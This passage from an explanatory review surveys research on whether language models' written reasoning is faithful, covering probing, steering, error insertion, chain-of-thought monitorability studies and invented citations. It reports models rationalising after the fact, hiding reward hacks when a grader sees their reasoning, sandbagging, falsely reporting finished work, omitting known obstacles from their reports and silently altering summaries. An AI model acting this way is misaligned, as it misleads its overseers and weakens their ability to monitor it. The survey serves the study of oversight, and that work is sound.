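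*Thought Anchors* (2025) replaces a step in the model's reasoning instead of deleting it. The model rewrites its reasoning many times from a chosen sentence onwards, and the researchers measure how much the answers change in the versions where the new sentence means something different. Sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, affected the answer more than sentences that recall a fact or do a calculation.

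Replacement can still understate a step's importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often reintroduce a removed idea later, so measuring its full effect requires keeping it out of the entire chain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate correctly from any point in its reasoning. Replacing a step wouldn't change the answer, even if the original step had moved the model towards it.

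### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs of a model's final answer in its activations just before it began reasoning. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They then subtracted the average activations before a "no" from the average before a "yes" to get a direction. For a new question, activations that pointed more strongly in this direction predicted a "yes".

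These are the results for Gemma 2 9B. A probe score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Probe score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. It also scored lowest on this task in the other four models, at 0.69 to 0.78. So the probe predicted the answer in advance most easily on tasks where the model hardly needed to reason, and on logic problems the model seems to have worked out more of the answer while writing.

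However, a predictable answer isn't necessarily settled. Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. On the questions about anachronisms, this changed more than half of the answers in every model, although the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models could usually reach the same answer without their reasoning, but the reasoning could still change their answer when it was present.

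Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar test on two small models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to use a tool, an outside program they can call. Probes predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the other cases the prediction changed along the way, which suggests that the reasoning sometimes affected the decision.

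### Pushing the model towards another answer

Steering tests whether the direction that a probe finds has any effect on the answer. While the models wrote, Cox and colleagues added the "yes" direction to their activations or subtracted it. This changed answers more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. They then had GPT-5-mini examine the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer, looking for two types of failure:

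- **Confabulation.** The model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. On one question about sport, the unaltered model gave a true premise and the right answer. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and changed its answer to match.
- **Non-entailment.** The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For instance, a model might write that Messi is a footballer and that free throws belong to basketball, then conclude that Messi plausibly shot a free throw.

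Some responses had both faults, and these became more common as the researchers steered harder.

Confabulation looks like post-hoc rationalisation, but steering might instead have produced the false belief that Messi plays basketball, and the model might then have reasoned from that belief to its answer. The text would then be a faithful account of reasoning that the researchers had distorted. Cox and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain non-entailment, where the answer changes without any support from the text. But they steered the model at every token it wrote, including the answer, so they may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it by switching off the steering just before the answer.

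The same doubt applies to the tool experiment. At the strongest setting, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way they steered the model. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one case, the user asked for the song "baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. The steered model wrote that the request wasn't about volume, then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

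Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. In one test, steering made it use a tool in 62% of the cases where it otherwise wouldn't have, compared with 29% when its reasoning was switched off. Reasoning gives the steering more tokens to act on, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, part of the effect may pass through the written steps, in which case they aren't just excuses for a decision already made, even if they read that way.

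*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* extends the finding to three model families, using multiple-choice questions. The researchers found a direction that tracks whether the model considers an option correct, and steering with it made the models invent reasoning for the chosen option. They saw less post-hoc reasoning on questions that needed step-by-step maths. Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and had some success reading its answers but little success changing them. These experiments all show what a model writes when researchers push it towards an answer, so they don't measure how often models rationalise in normal use.

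Another test is to remove information from the model's activations. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer questions with and without reasoning, and identified the internal concepts that were active both times. Removing these shared concepts made the answer much less likely, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. The researchers treat a large drop in the answer's probability as evidence of faithful reasoning. However, a model that chose its answer first and then wrote reasoning to fit it could also have the same concepts active both times. They also found that some concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning, which is hard to detect by reading alone.

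### Two computations traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more detailed method, which follows a computation from one internal component to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but the tracing showed that it used parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

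Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method of calculating. Learning to calculate therefore gave it no ability to report how it calculates. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects likewise gave conventional reasons for choices whose causes they couldn't observe. But the model explained its method only after answering, so the case doesn't show whether a chain of thought written before the answer is faithful.

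The other case does involve a chain of thought. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but it can't compute such a cosine internally. Without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. When the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4, the model worked backwards from that answer. It divided 4 by 5 internally to get 0.8 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 in its text, which appeared to confirm the user's answer.

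The researchers checked this by suppressing the components involved, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. They also gave the model an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, and it calculated the root correctly whatever answer the user suggested. The same model that rationalised when it was unable to do a calculation could therefore reason faithfully on one within its ability.

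Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words. The researchers also chose prompts where they had a good idea of what they would find. These cases show that both kinds of misreporting occur in one small model, but not how common they are.

### Written reasoning matters more on harder tasks

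Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the role of written reasoning changes with difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, such as a 7 in place of a 2. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, the error should carry through to the answer.

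| Task | Gemma 2 9B's normal accuracy | Errors carried through, Gemma 2 9B | Errors carried through, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% |

Errors carried through more often on tasks the models found harder. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed a weaker and less regular pattern, with rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%.

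The inserted errors were numerical in the school maths and verbal in the other tasks, which could have distorted the comparison. Jia and Mu therefore also put numerical errors into hard arithmetic problems, and 64.5% carried through in Gemma, compared with 3.9% in the school maths. Some of the figures for the hard puzzles are too high because the software marked some correct answers as wrong. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found that 24% of errors carried through in the puzzles, 15% in the exam questions and none in the school maths. The order is the same as in the software's figures, but the differences are smaller.

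The rate at which errors carry through is also hard to interpret. The model may rely on the altered step, or it may be unable to tell that the step is wrong. Among the exam subjects, the rate was lowest for high-school psychology (7.5%) and highest for "global facts" (53.7%), a subject that mostly tests recall. Some of the inserted errors were confident statements of a wrong answer. A model that doesn't know a fact may accept such a statement, which would raise the rate without showing that the model's own reasoning affected its answer.

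Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Reasoning Theater*. They only read the models' activations, and they tested much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, a probe could identify the final answer long before someone reading the chain of thought could. On difficult science questions, they found genuine reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

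Boppana and colleagues also looked at where a model backtracked or seemed to have a sudden insight. This happened almost only in responses where the probe's reading changed a lot, so the backtracking and insights seem to reflect real uncertainty. But a model's reasoning can still be unfaithful on hard problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku rationalised on the cosine problem because it was too hard for the model and the user had supplied an answer.

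### Testing a step can change how the model uses it

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) argue that corrupting a step to measure the role of a model's written reasoning can change that role. They studied GPT-OSS 20B as it added three-digit numbers. To add 435 to 111, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546 in its chain of thought. If it uses the written 511, changing that number to 611 just before it adds 30 should make the next result 641.

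On average across the steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the line above, it gave the original answer about half the time, so it must have been able to get that answer from the question or from earlier steps.

Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after an error, and read 60 of the results:

| What the model did | Share of responses |
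|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% |
| Reasoned from the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |
| Added a detour that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

One detour came in the sum 252 + 175. The altered text began by adding 500 instead of 100, so the model subtracted 325 and still reached the correct total of 427. The model built this reasoning to reach an answer it already had. But the inserted error may have caused the rationalisation, since the original chain needed no detour.

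To test that idea, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns, which control how much it draws on each earlier token, as it read unaltered sums. They then forced the model to use those patterns while it read an altered sum. This raised the rate at which the model followed the altered number at the second addition from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from other altered sums, the rate was 14.7%, so forcing a pattern on the model didn't by itself cause the increase.

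The model seems to detect that a step looks wrong and rely on it less, so its normal reliance on the step could be much greater than the simple test suggests. The same could be true of Gemma's 3.9% on school maths, since a model that attends closely to its reasoning is also more likely to detect an error in it.

The 73.3% doesn't measure normal reliance either. Forcing attention patterns on a model is also an intervention, and Kang and colleagues note that interventions can sometimes activate pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use. They also studied only simple addition in detail, and most of the other steps showed a weaker effect. Probes avoid intervening because they read activations without changing them, but a probe alone can show only that an answer was predictable, not that the reasoning didn't affect it.

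## How faithfulness changes with size, training and length of reasoning

Results from small open models may not hold for the much larger ones behind popular chatbots. Developers have also changed how they train models and how long the models reason. Early research suggested that stated reasoning becomes less faithful as models grow. Later studies suggest that training and the length of the reasoning matter at least as much, although many of these studies measure monitorability instead of faithfulness.

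### Larger models and the problem of accuracy

The concern about size goes back to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who paraphrased models' chains of thought or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answers changed. According to Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, they found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models, and that models varied widely in how much they relied on their written reasoning.

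Bentham and colleagues (2024) replied that this kind of measure partly tracks accuracy. If a large model answers 95% of questions correctly with or without written reasoning, it gets only 5% wrong each way, so its two sets of answers can differ on at most 10% of the questions. A small model that scores 40% each way could change its answer to every question. The large model therefore looks less dependent on its reasoning partly because it knows more answers. The comparison shows that it could have answered without writing anything, but not that it ignored the reasoning it wrote.

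Both papers date from before developers began training models to reason at length. Šekrst also describes newer work by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, who found that the task and the training mattered more than size. Written reasoning had more influence in problems that need a lot of computation and in models tuned for reasoning. Larger models without that tuning tended to bypass their written reasoning.

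### Instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared eight open models with different training. They used multiple-choice questions on common sense and graduate science, and others from law-school admission tests. Earlier research had found that writing out steps helped little on most of these kinds of question. They recorded each model's answer before it reasoned, then measured the probability it gave to its final answer after each step.

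| Kind of model | Training | Answers that changed after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Example answers and human feedback | 25% |
| Reasoning | Further reinforcement learning on reasoning | 24% |
| Distilled | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers | 65% |

The instruction-tuned models' confidence usually stayed flat, though it moved more on the hard science questions. This flatness is what we would expect if they had settled on an answer before they began writing. The distilled models' confidence rose as they wrote, often sharply at the last step. The reasoning models changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but they corrected more mistakes when they did.

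The 65% figure doesn't mean the distilled models are more faithful. They were much less certain at the start, so they had more left to work out. They had also learned from examples that always put reasoning before the answer, so their immediate answers may have been unusually poor.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added hints to the questions. In the two smaller distilled models, chains of thought that never credited the hint still moved the model towards the hinted answer, so a chain of thought can affect the answer while omitting an important reason for it. In the reasoning models, confidence in the hinted answer was already high before the first step, even when the text later acknowledged the hint. A chain of thought can therefore report a reason correctly without affecting the answer. Tests that delete or corrupt steps measure only the effect on the answer.

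### Why monitorability is not faithfulness

For the largest models, the main evidence comes from OpenAI's measurements of monitorability. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues had a second model, the monitor, read what a model wrote and answer a specific question about that model's behaviour, such as whether a hint affected its answer, which theorem it used, or whether it cheated on a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly.

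An unfaithful chain of thought can still be monitorable. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can multiply 2 by 2 can still follow it. A faithful chain of thought can also be impossible to monitor, for example if it is in French and the monitor can't read French.

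Guan and colleagues argue that faithfulness is too strict a requirement for a safety check and may be impossible to measure. That makes sense if the aim is to catch a model cheating, but it doesn't help someone who wants the reasons for a particular answer. A monitor might detect every case of cheating without showing why the model gave that answer.

Their score multiplies how often the monitor flags cases with the behaviour by how often it clears cases without it. A monitor that flags 90% of cases with the behaviour and clears 80% of those without it scores 0.72. One that flags a random half of all cases scores 0.25, and one that flags every case scores 0.

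Tests with hints need an adjustment because a model may pick the hinted answer by chance. Suppose a model picks an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must have caused at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor gets the full detection score if it flags at least 71% of those answers.

This scoring is lenient. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so the hint caused 80 of every 85 answers that match it. A monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still receive the maximum score.

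### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Guan and colleagues ran models at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model writes before it answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answers.

Anthropic found that unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, which seems to conflict with Guan and colleagues' result. But Guan and colleagues changed how much the same model wrote on the same tasks, whereas Anthropic compared responses that mentioned a hint with responses that didn't. In Anthropic's comparison, a difficult question might have made a model both write more and leave out the hint.

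Some influences stayed hard to detect. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports very low scores on a test of whether a model sides with the user in a personal dispute. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen models almost never gave the user's opinion as a reason for their verdict. The monitors in OpenAI's study were all OpenAI models, which may find OpenAI's chains of thought easier to read than other companies'.

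Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, made monitoring easier. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, without the new chain of thought behind it. A model's answers to follow-up questions therefore seem less informative than the reasoning it writes while working them out.

The study also tested the effect of model size. OpenAI trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pre-training computation, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation per answer. The exact relationship is uncertain because OpenAI trained each size only once and the medium-sized model didn't fit the pattern well.

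### What reinforcement learning did in 2025

Reinforcement learning could raise or lower monitorability. It favours chains of thought that help the model reach a good answer, which can make the model more likely to write down useful steps. But if training also penalises length, the model may learn to leave out anything it doesn't need.

Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. Monitorability mostly rose and fell with the length of the chains of thought. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully harm monitorability at that scale, but warned that two runs were not enough to settle the question.

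One apparent decline in monitorability was a measurement error. In a test of whether o3 would deliberately give wrong answers to avoid looking too capable, the monitorability score fell late in training. By then, o3 had almost stopped doing this, and many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. The monitor found no sign of intent in them, so the scoring method counted them as misses. Guan and colleagues later fixed this by using some of the responses to decide whether the effect was real and the rest to calculate the score. With the new method, late training had too few valid cases to report a score.

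### The drop with GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decrease came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Some were empty or nearly empty. The gap between the models narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

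On two tests, Astra stayed harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In one, the model diagnoses a patient, and the researchers sometimes include the patient's opinion about the diagnosis. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". This looks like post-hoc rationalisation. However, the patient's opinion is always correct in this test, so it may also have led the model to notice symptoms that do support the diagnosis. In that case, the chain of thought would omit the opinion's influence but otherwise be accurate.

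Astra's final answers, however, mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Young found the opposite pattern in open models, which often mentioned hints in their chains of thought but rarely in their answers. A model's answers can therefore become more likely to mention an influence while its chain of thought becomes less informative.

The earlier study followed single models through training, whereas Astra and Sol may differ in many ways at once, so Astra's results don't show that reinforcement learning became harmful after 2025. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) separates some of the possible causes. Models that were better at predicting text after pre-training could solve more problems without writing out any reasoning, and some changes in architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and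 training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI concludes from these findings that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, although neither ability is the same as low monitorability.

Astra fits this account, since OpenAI found that it could do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could. According to its system card, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by how long people take, may have grown about tenfold. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026, on LessWrong) collects further evidence that models that predict text better are also better at answering without written reasoning. This evidence is a correlation, and such models tend to be better at most things.

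Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some tests of chain-of-thought monitoring. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on AISI's pre-release tests of models.

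### Summaries that silently change the source

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (October 2026) found a related failure that also grows with size and training. They asked models to summarise documents that made claims the models would reject. They use "faithful" to mean that a summary reports the source as written, not that the model gives a true account of its reasoning.

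They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were nearly identical, but one presented a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting claim. The researchers measured how much less often a model reported the conflicting claim accurately:

| Model family | Smaller model | Gap, percentage points | Larger model | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 7.2 | 70 billion | 26.1 |
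| OLMo 3, after preference optimisation | 7 billion | 11.3 | 32 billion | 24.7 |
| Tülu 3, final version | 8 billion | 23.2 | 70 billion | 31.4 |

Most of the increase came with preference optimisation. In the larger Tülu 3 model, the gap was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after preference optimisation. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed the source's claim with no sign of the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

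Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training data to treat an accurate summary of a harmful claim as a bad response. They tested this by rebuilding the preference data so that accurate summaries were the preferred responses, then repeating only the preference training. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Safety training is only part of the cause, since removing the safety data lowered the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although it helped more on safety topics.

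The changes are often less silent than the headline result suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of any model (32.3 points), but on safety topics it mainly refused to summarise, which a user can see. It silently reversed the claim in 1.3% of cases. When seven models summarised real health-misinformation posts, they silently reversed the claim in 2 of 4,592 responses. More often they weakened the wording, such as by changing "confirmed" to "claims".

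Asking models to reason first didn't solve the problem, and it widened the gap for the larger Llama model to 40.7 points. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its chain of thought typically covered structure and style and never mentioned the change. In its own chain of thought, Claude usually argued that the source was misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern especially dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible. But Claude's reasoning is easier to monitor than GPT-4o's, because a reader could predict from it that the summary would depart from the source. It may well also be a faithful account of why Claude changed the summary.

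### Why unfaithful accounts persist

One explanation is that training rewards correct answers without checking whether the model's account of them is true. This fits Anthropic's experiment in which models rewarded for following wrong hints seldom mentioned them. Šekrst notes that when Anthropic instead gave a Claude model more training on maths and coding, faithfulness improved early and then levelled off. Rewarding answers can make reasoning somewhat more faithful, presumably because hard problems require written steps, but it doesn't reward reporting everything that influenced the answer.

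In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for chains of thought that were informative about their own output. Monitorability improved in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In models without that problem, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the answer. But a persuasive rationalisation is also informative about the answer it supports, so such a reward can make reasoning and answers more consistent without making the reasoning a true account of how the model reached its answer.

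A second explanation is that human raters prefer tidy, sensible reasons, so models learn to produce them whether or not they are true. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest this partly explains why distilled models, which had no further training on human preferences, relied more on their written reasoning. They did not test this explanation, and the distilled models also differ in other ways. The experiment with rebuilt preference data shows that training on preferences can teach models to misreport a document, but it did not test how models explain their own answers.

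There is better evidence that grading the chain of thought can make it less revealing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety report on a small training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. Guan and colleagues trained a model to avoid mentioning three topics in its chain of thought, and monitorability fell on only one of their 13 evaluations. Such pressure can therefore have a narrow effect, at least when the topics are rare in training. This pressure may not explain Astra, because OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought.

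The third explanation, that capable models can settle many questions without writing anything down, has the most direct support. Boppana and colleagues could read a model's answers to easy questions from its activations long before the chain of thought revealed them. Guan and colleagues found chains of thought that really were unmonitorable in only one of their tests of misbehaviour, in which a model's tools fail and it may falsely report that it finished the task. This is probably because telling such a lie takes no working out.

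As models improve, they can answer more questions this way, so their chains of thought may become less informative even if nobody trains them to hide anything. This would explain Astra's short, empty chains of thought. It explains the diagnosis test less well, because Astra wrote at length there and still didn't reveal that the patient's opinion had affected its answer.

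## What an invented citation shows about stated reasoning

Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a source may wonder whether it invents its reasons too. The studies of invented references and the studies of stated reasoning used different tasks and mostly different models, so their results don't answer this directly. The case for distrust rests on an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. By citing a work, a writer indicates where a claim came from.
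2. A claim can't have come from a work that doesn't exist.
3. So a model that cites an invented work gives a false account of its grounds.
4. The same model writes its stated reasoning, under similar pressure to look well supported.
5. So its stated reasoning deserves similar distrust.

The argument's two weakest assumptions are that citations show where a claim came from, and that reasons and citations come under the same pressure.

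### Citations can point to support instead of origin

A historian who knows from years of reading that bread prices rose in a certain decade may write the sentence first and look for a reference later. Readers don't mind as long as the reference supports the sentence, because they use it to check the claim, not to learn how the historian came to believe it. If citations work this way, an invented one is a false statement about what has been published, not about the writer's reasoning.

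Training adjusts a language model's parameters slightly for each piece of text and keeps no record of which facts came from which documents. A model answering from memory therefore usually can't report where a claim came from, even when the reference it gives is real.

When a model answers from documents it has been given, a citation is more clearly a claim about where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call it "a promise about provenance". They tested such citations by planting phrases in the documents, as Wallat and colleagues had done. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman TV episode, and the model cited the plot summary instead. On three sets of questions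 based on Wikipedia, the citations for between 9% and 15% of cited sentences switched to the altered passage.

All of these sources were real, so the citation failure that most resembles giving a false reason is citing a real source that the model didn't use.

Even if an invented source counts as a false account of an answer's origin, it is only one kind. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors about outside information. A model makes a false attribution when it credits something that didn't influence its answer, and an omission when it fails to credit something that did. Citing a nonexistent work resembles a false attribution, whereas tests with planted hints count omissions. A model that credits everything makes no omissions, so a high rate of one error doesn't imply a high rate of the other.

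Stated reasons sometimes contain false attributions. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B attributed a choice to a show's fame when the choice depended mainly on the show's position in a list. But most measured rates of unfaithful reasoning concern omissions, and an invented citation is poor evidence about omissions.

### Whether reasons come under the same pressure

Users mostly read final answers, and so do many of the people and programs that grade models during training. The pressure to look well supported is therefore strongest in the answer, where the citations are. A model can be more candid in its chain of thought. When o1-preview listed invented references for a brownie recipe, only its chain of thought mentioned that it couldn't retrieve links. That difference would probably shrink if developers graded the chain of thought too. An explanation that a model gives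 afterwards is also an answer to the user, so an invented citation is a stronger reason to distrust that explanation than to distrust the chain of thought.

The causes differ too. A model often invents a reference because it can't recall a suitable one, but it can rationalise an answer even when it has the facts it needs. More knowledge should therefore make invented references rarer, but a user's opinion may still influence the model's answer. Consistent with this, invented references became much rarer between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessors'. The comparison is only suggestive because it involves different models and monitorability isn't the same as faithfulness.

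Rewarding only correct answers may contribute to both failures. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents switched to planted passages about as often as the original model, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

A prompt can also all but force a model to make something up. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a model invented a file name because its instructions required a reply in a fixed format with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model reported that the file was missing. A user who demands five references and nothing else puts a model in a similar position, and what it invents may have little to do with how it explains itself elsewhere.

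### Coming before the answer is not enough

A citation usually follows the sentence it supports, so it comes too late to have shaped that sentence. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. This is a good reason to trust a chain of thought more than a citation, but text that comes before an answer doesn't always affect it.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this with sources that are part of the reasoning. They gave seven open models legal questions and told them to name the law or precedent they relied on. The models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of responses. The researchers then kept the facts of each case the same and changed the law. For example, instead of asking whether a state had violated the right to private life, they asked whether it had violated the right not to be tortured. Changing the law changed 31.0% to 58.6%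 of verdicts, depending on the model, while only rewording the original question changed 13.8% to 23.3%.

So the law made a difference, but the verdict often stayed the same. That doesn't prove that the models ignored the law in those cases, because the correct answer to the original question was "no" in half of them and may well have been "no" for the other right too. Sadhu and colleagues recognise this problem and regard cases where the two correct answers differ as a cleaner test.

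Their lowest figures, 0% to 21.7%, are even harder to interpret. In that task, models chose which of five statements described a precedent, and the researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text unchanged. A good lawyer could often choose correctly from that text without knowing the name.

There is also evidence that a chain of thought can affect a model's answer even when it fails a test with planted hints. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed and trained the models to forget individual steps. For one small Llama model, forgetting a single step changed the answer in at least half of the chains they could examine. This test is easy to pass, because a chain needs only one influential step.

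### References can be looked up, but reasons need experiments

Anyone can check a citation by searching for its title, but reading a chain of thought closely reveals little about which parts of it mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the reasoning that two models wrote for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They then asked 80 graduates to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion had changed the later one. The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

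In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the line "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that line, the model wrote something else next. Most people would guess that the sentence depended on an earlier one that gave the distance.

The example also shows a limit of the test. The deleted line affected what the model wrote next, but the figure of 60 metres obviously came from the problem. The graduates may have been looking for logical support, while the test measured what prompted the next sentence. The problems were also so easy that the models may hardly have needed to write anything to solve them. Still, the graduates did barely better than chance even though they had been told exactly what to look for.

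### How the two failures come apart

Invented sources and unfaithful reasoning can occur together or separately. Suppose a user asks whether a tenant should get a deposit back, and mentions that they think the tenant is right. These are four imaginary responses in which the model sides with the tenant:

| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Real source** | The model cites a real case and applies its rule. Reversing the rule would reverse the answer. | The model cites a real case and seems to apply its rule, but it agreed with the tenant only because the user did. |
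| **Invented source** | The model applies a rule it remembers, and reversing the rule would reverse the answer. It can't recall which case the rule comes from, so it makes one up. | The model agrees with the tenant only because the user did, then makes up a case to justify the answer. |

Sadhu and colleagues describe both mixed cases. A model can invent a citation even though its verdict follows the real law, or it can cite a real and relevant law that has no effect on its verdict.

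An invented source is evidence of unfaithful reasoning only if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 20 contain an invented source and 30 have unfaithful reasoning. If the two failures are unrelated, about 6 of the 20 answers with invented sources will also have unfaithful reasoning. That is 30%, the same rate as for all 100 answers, so a reader who finds an invented source learns nothing about the reasoning. If 12 of the 20 have unfaithful reasoning, the rate is 60%, twice the rate for all the answers.

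Nobody knows how often invented citations and post-hoc rationalisation occur in the same answer, because the experiments on references did not test the reasoning in those answers. They probably occur together sometimes, since both can happen when a question is too hard for the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the answer the user suggested when it couldn't compute a cosine, and models invent references when they can't recall real ones.

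### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

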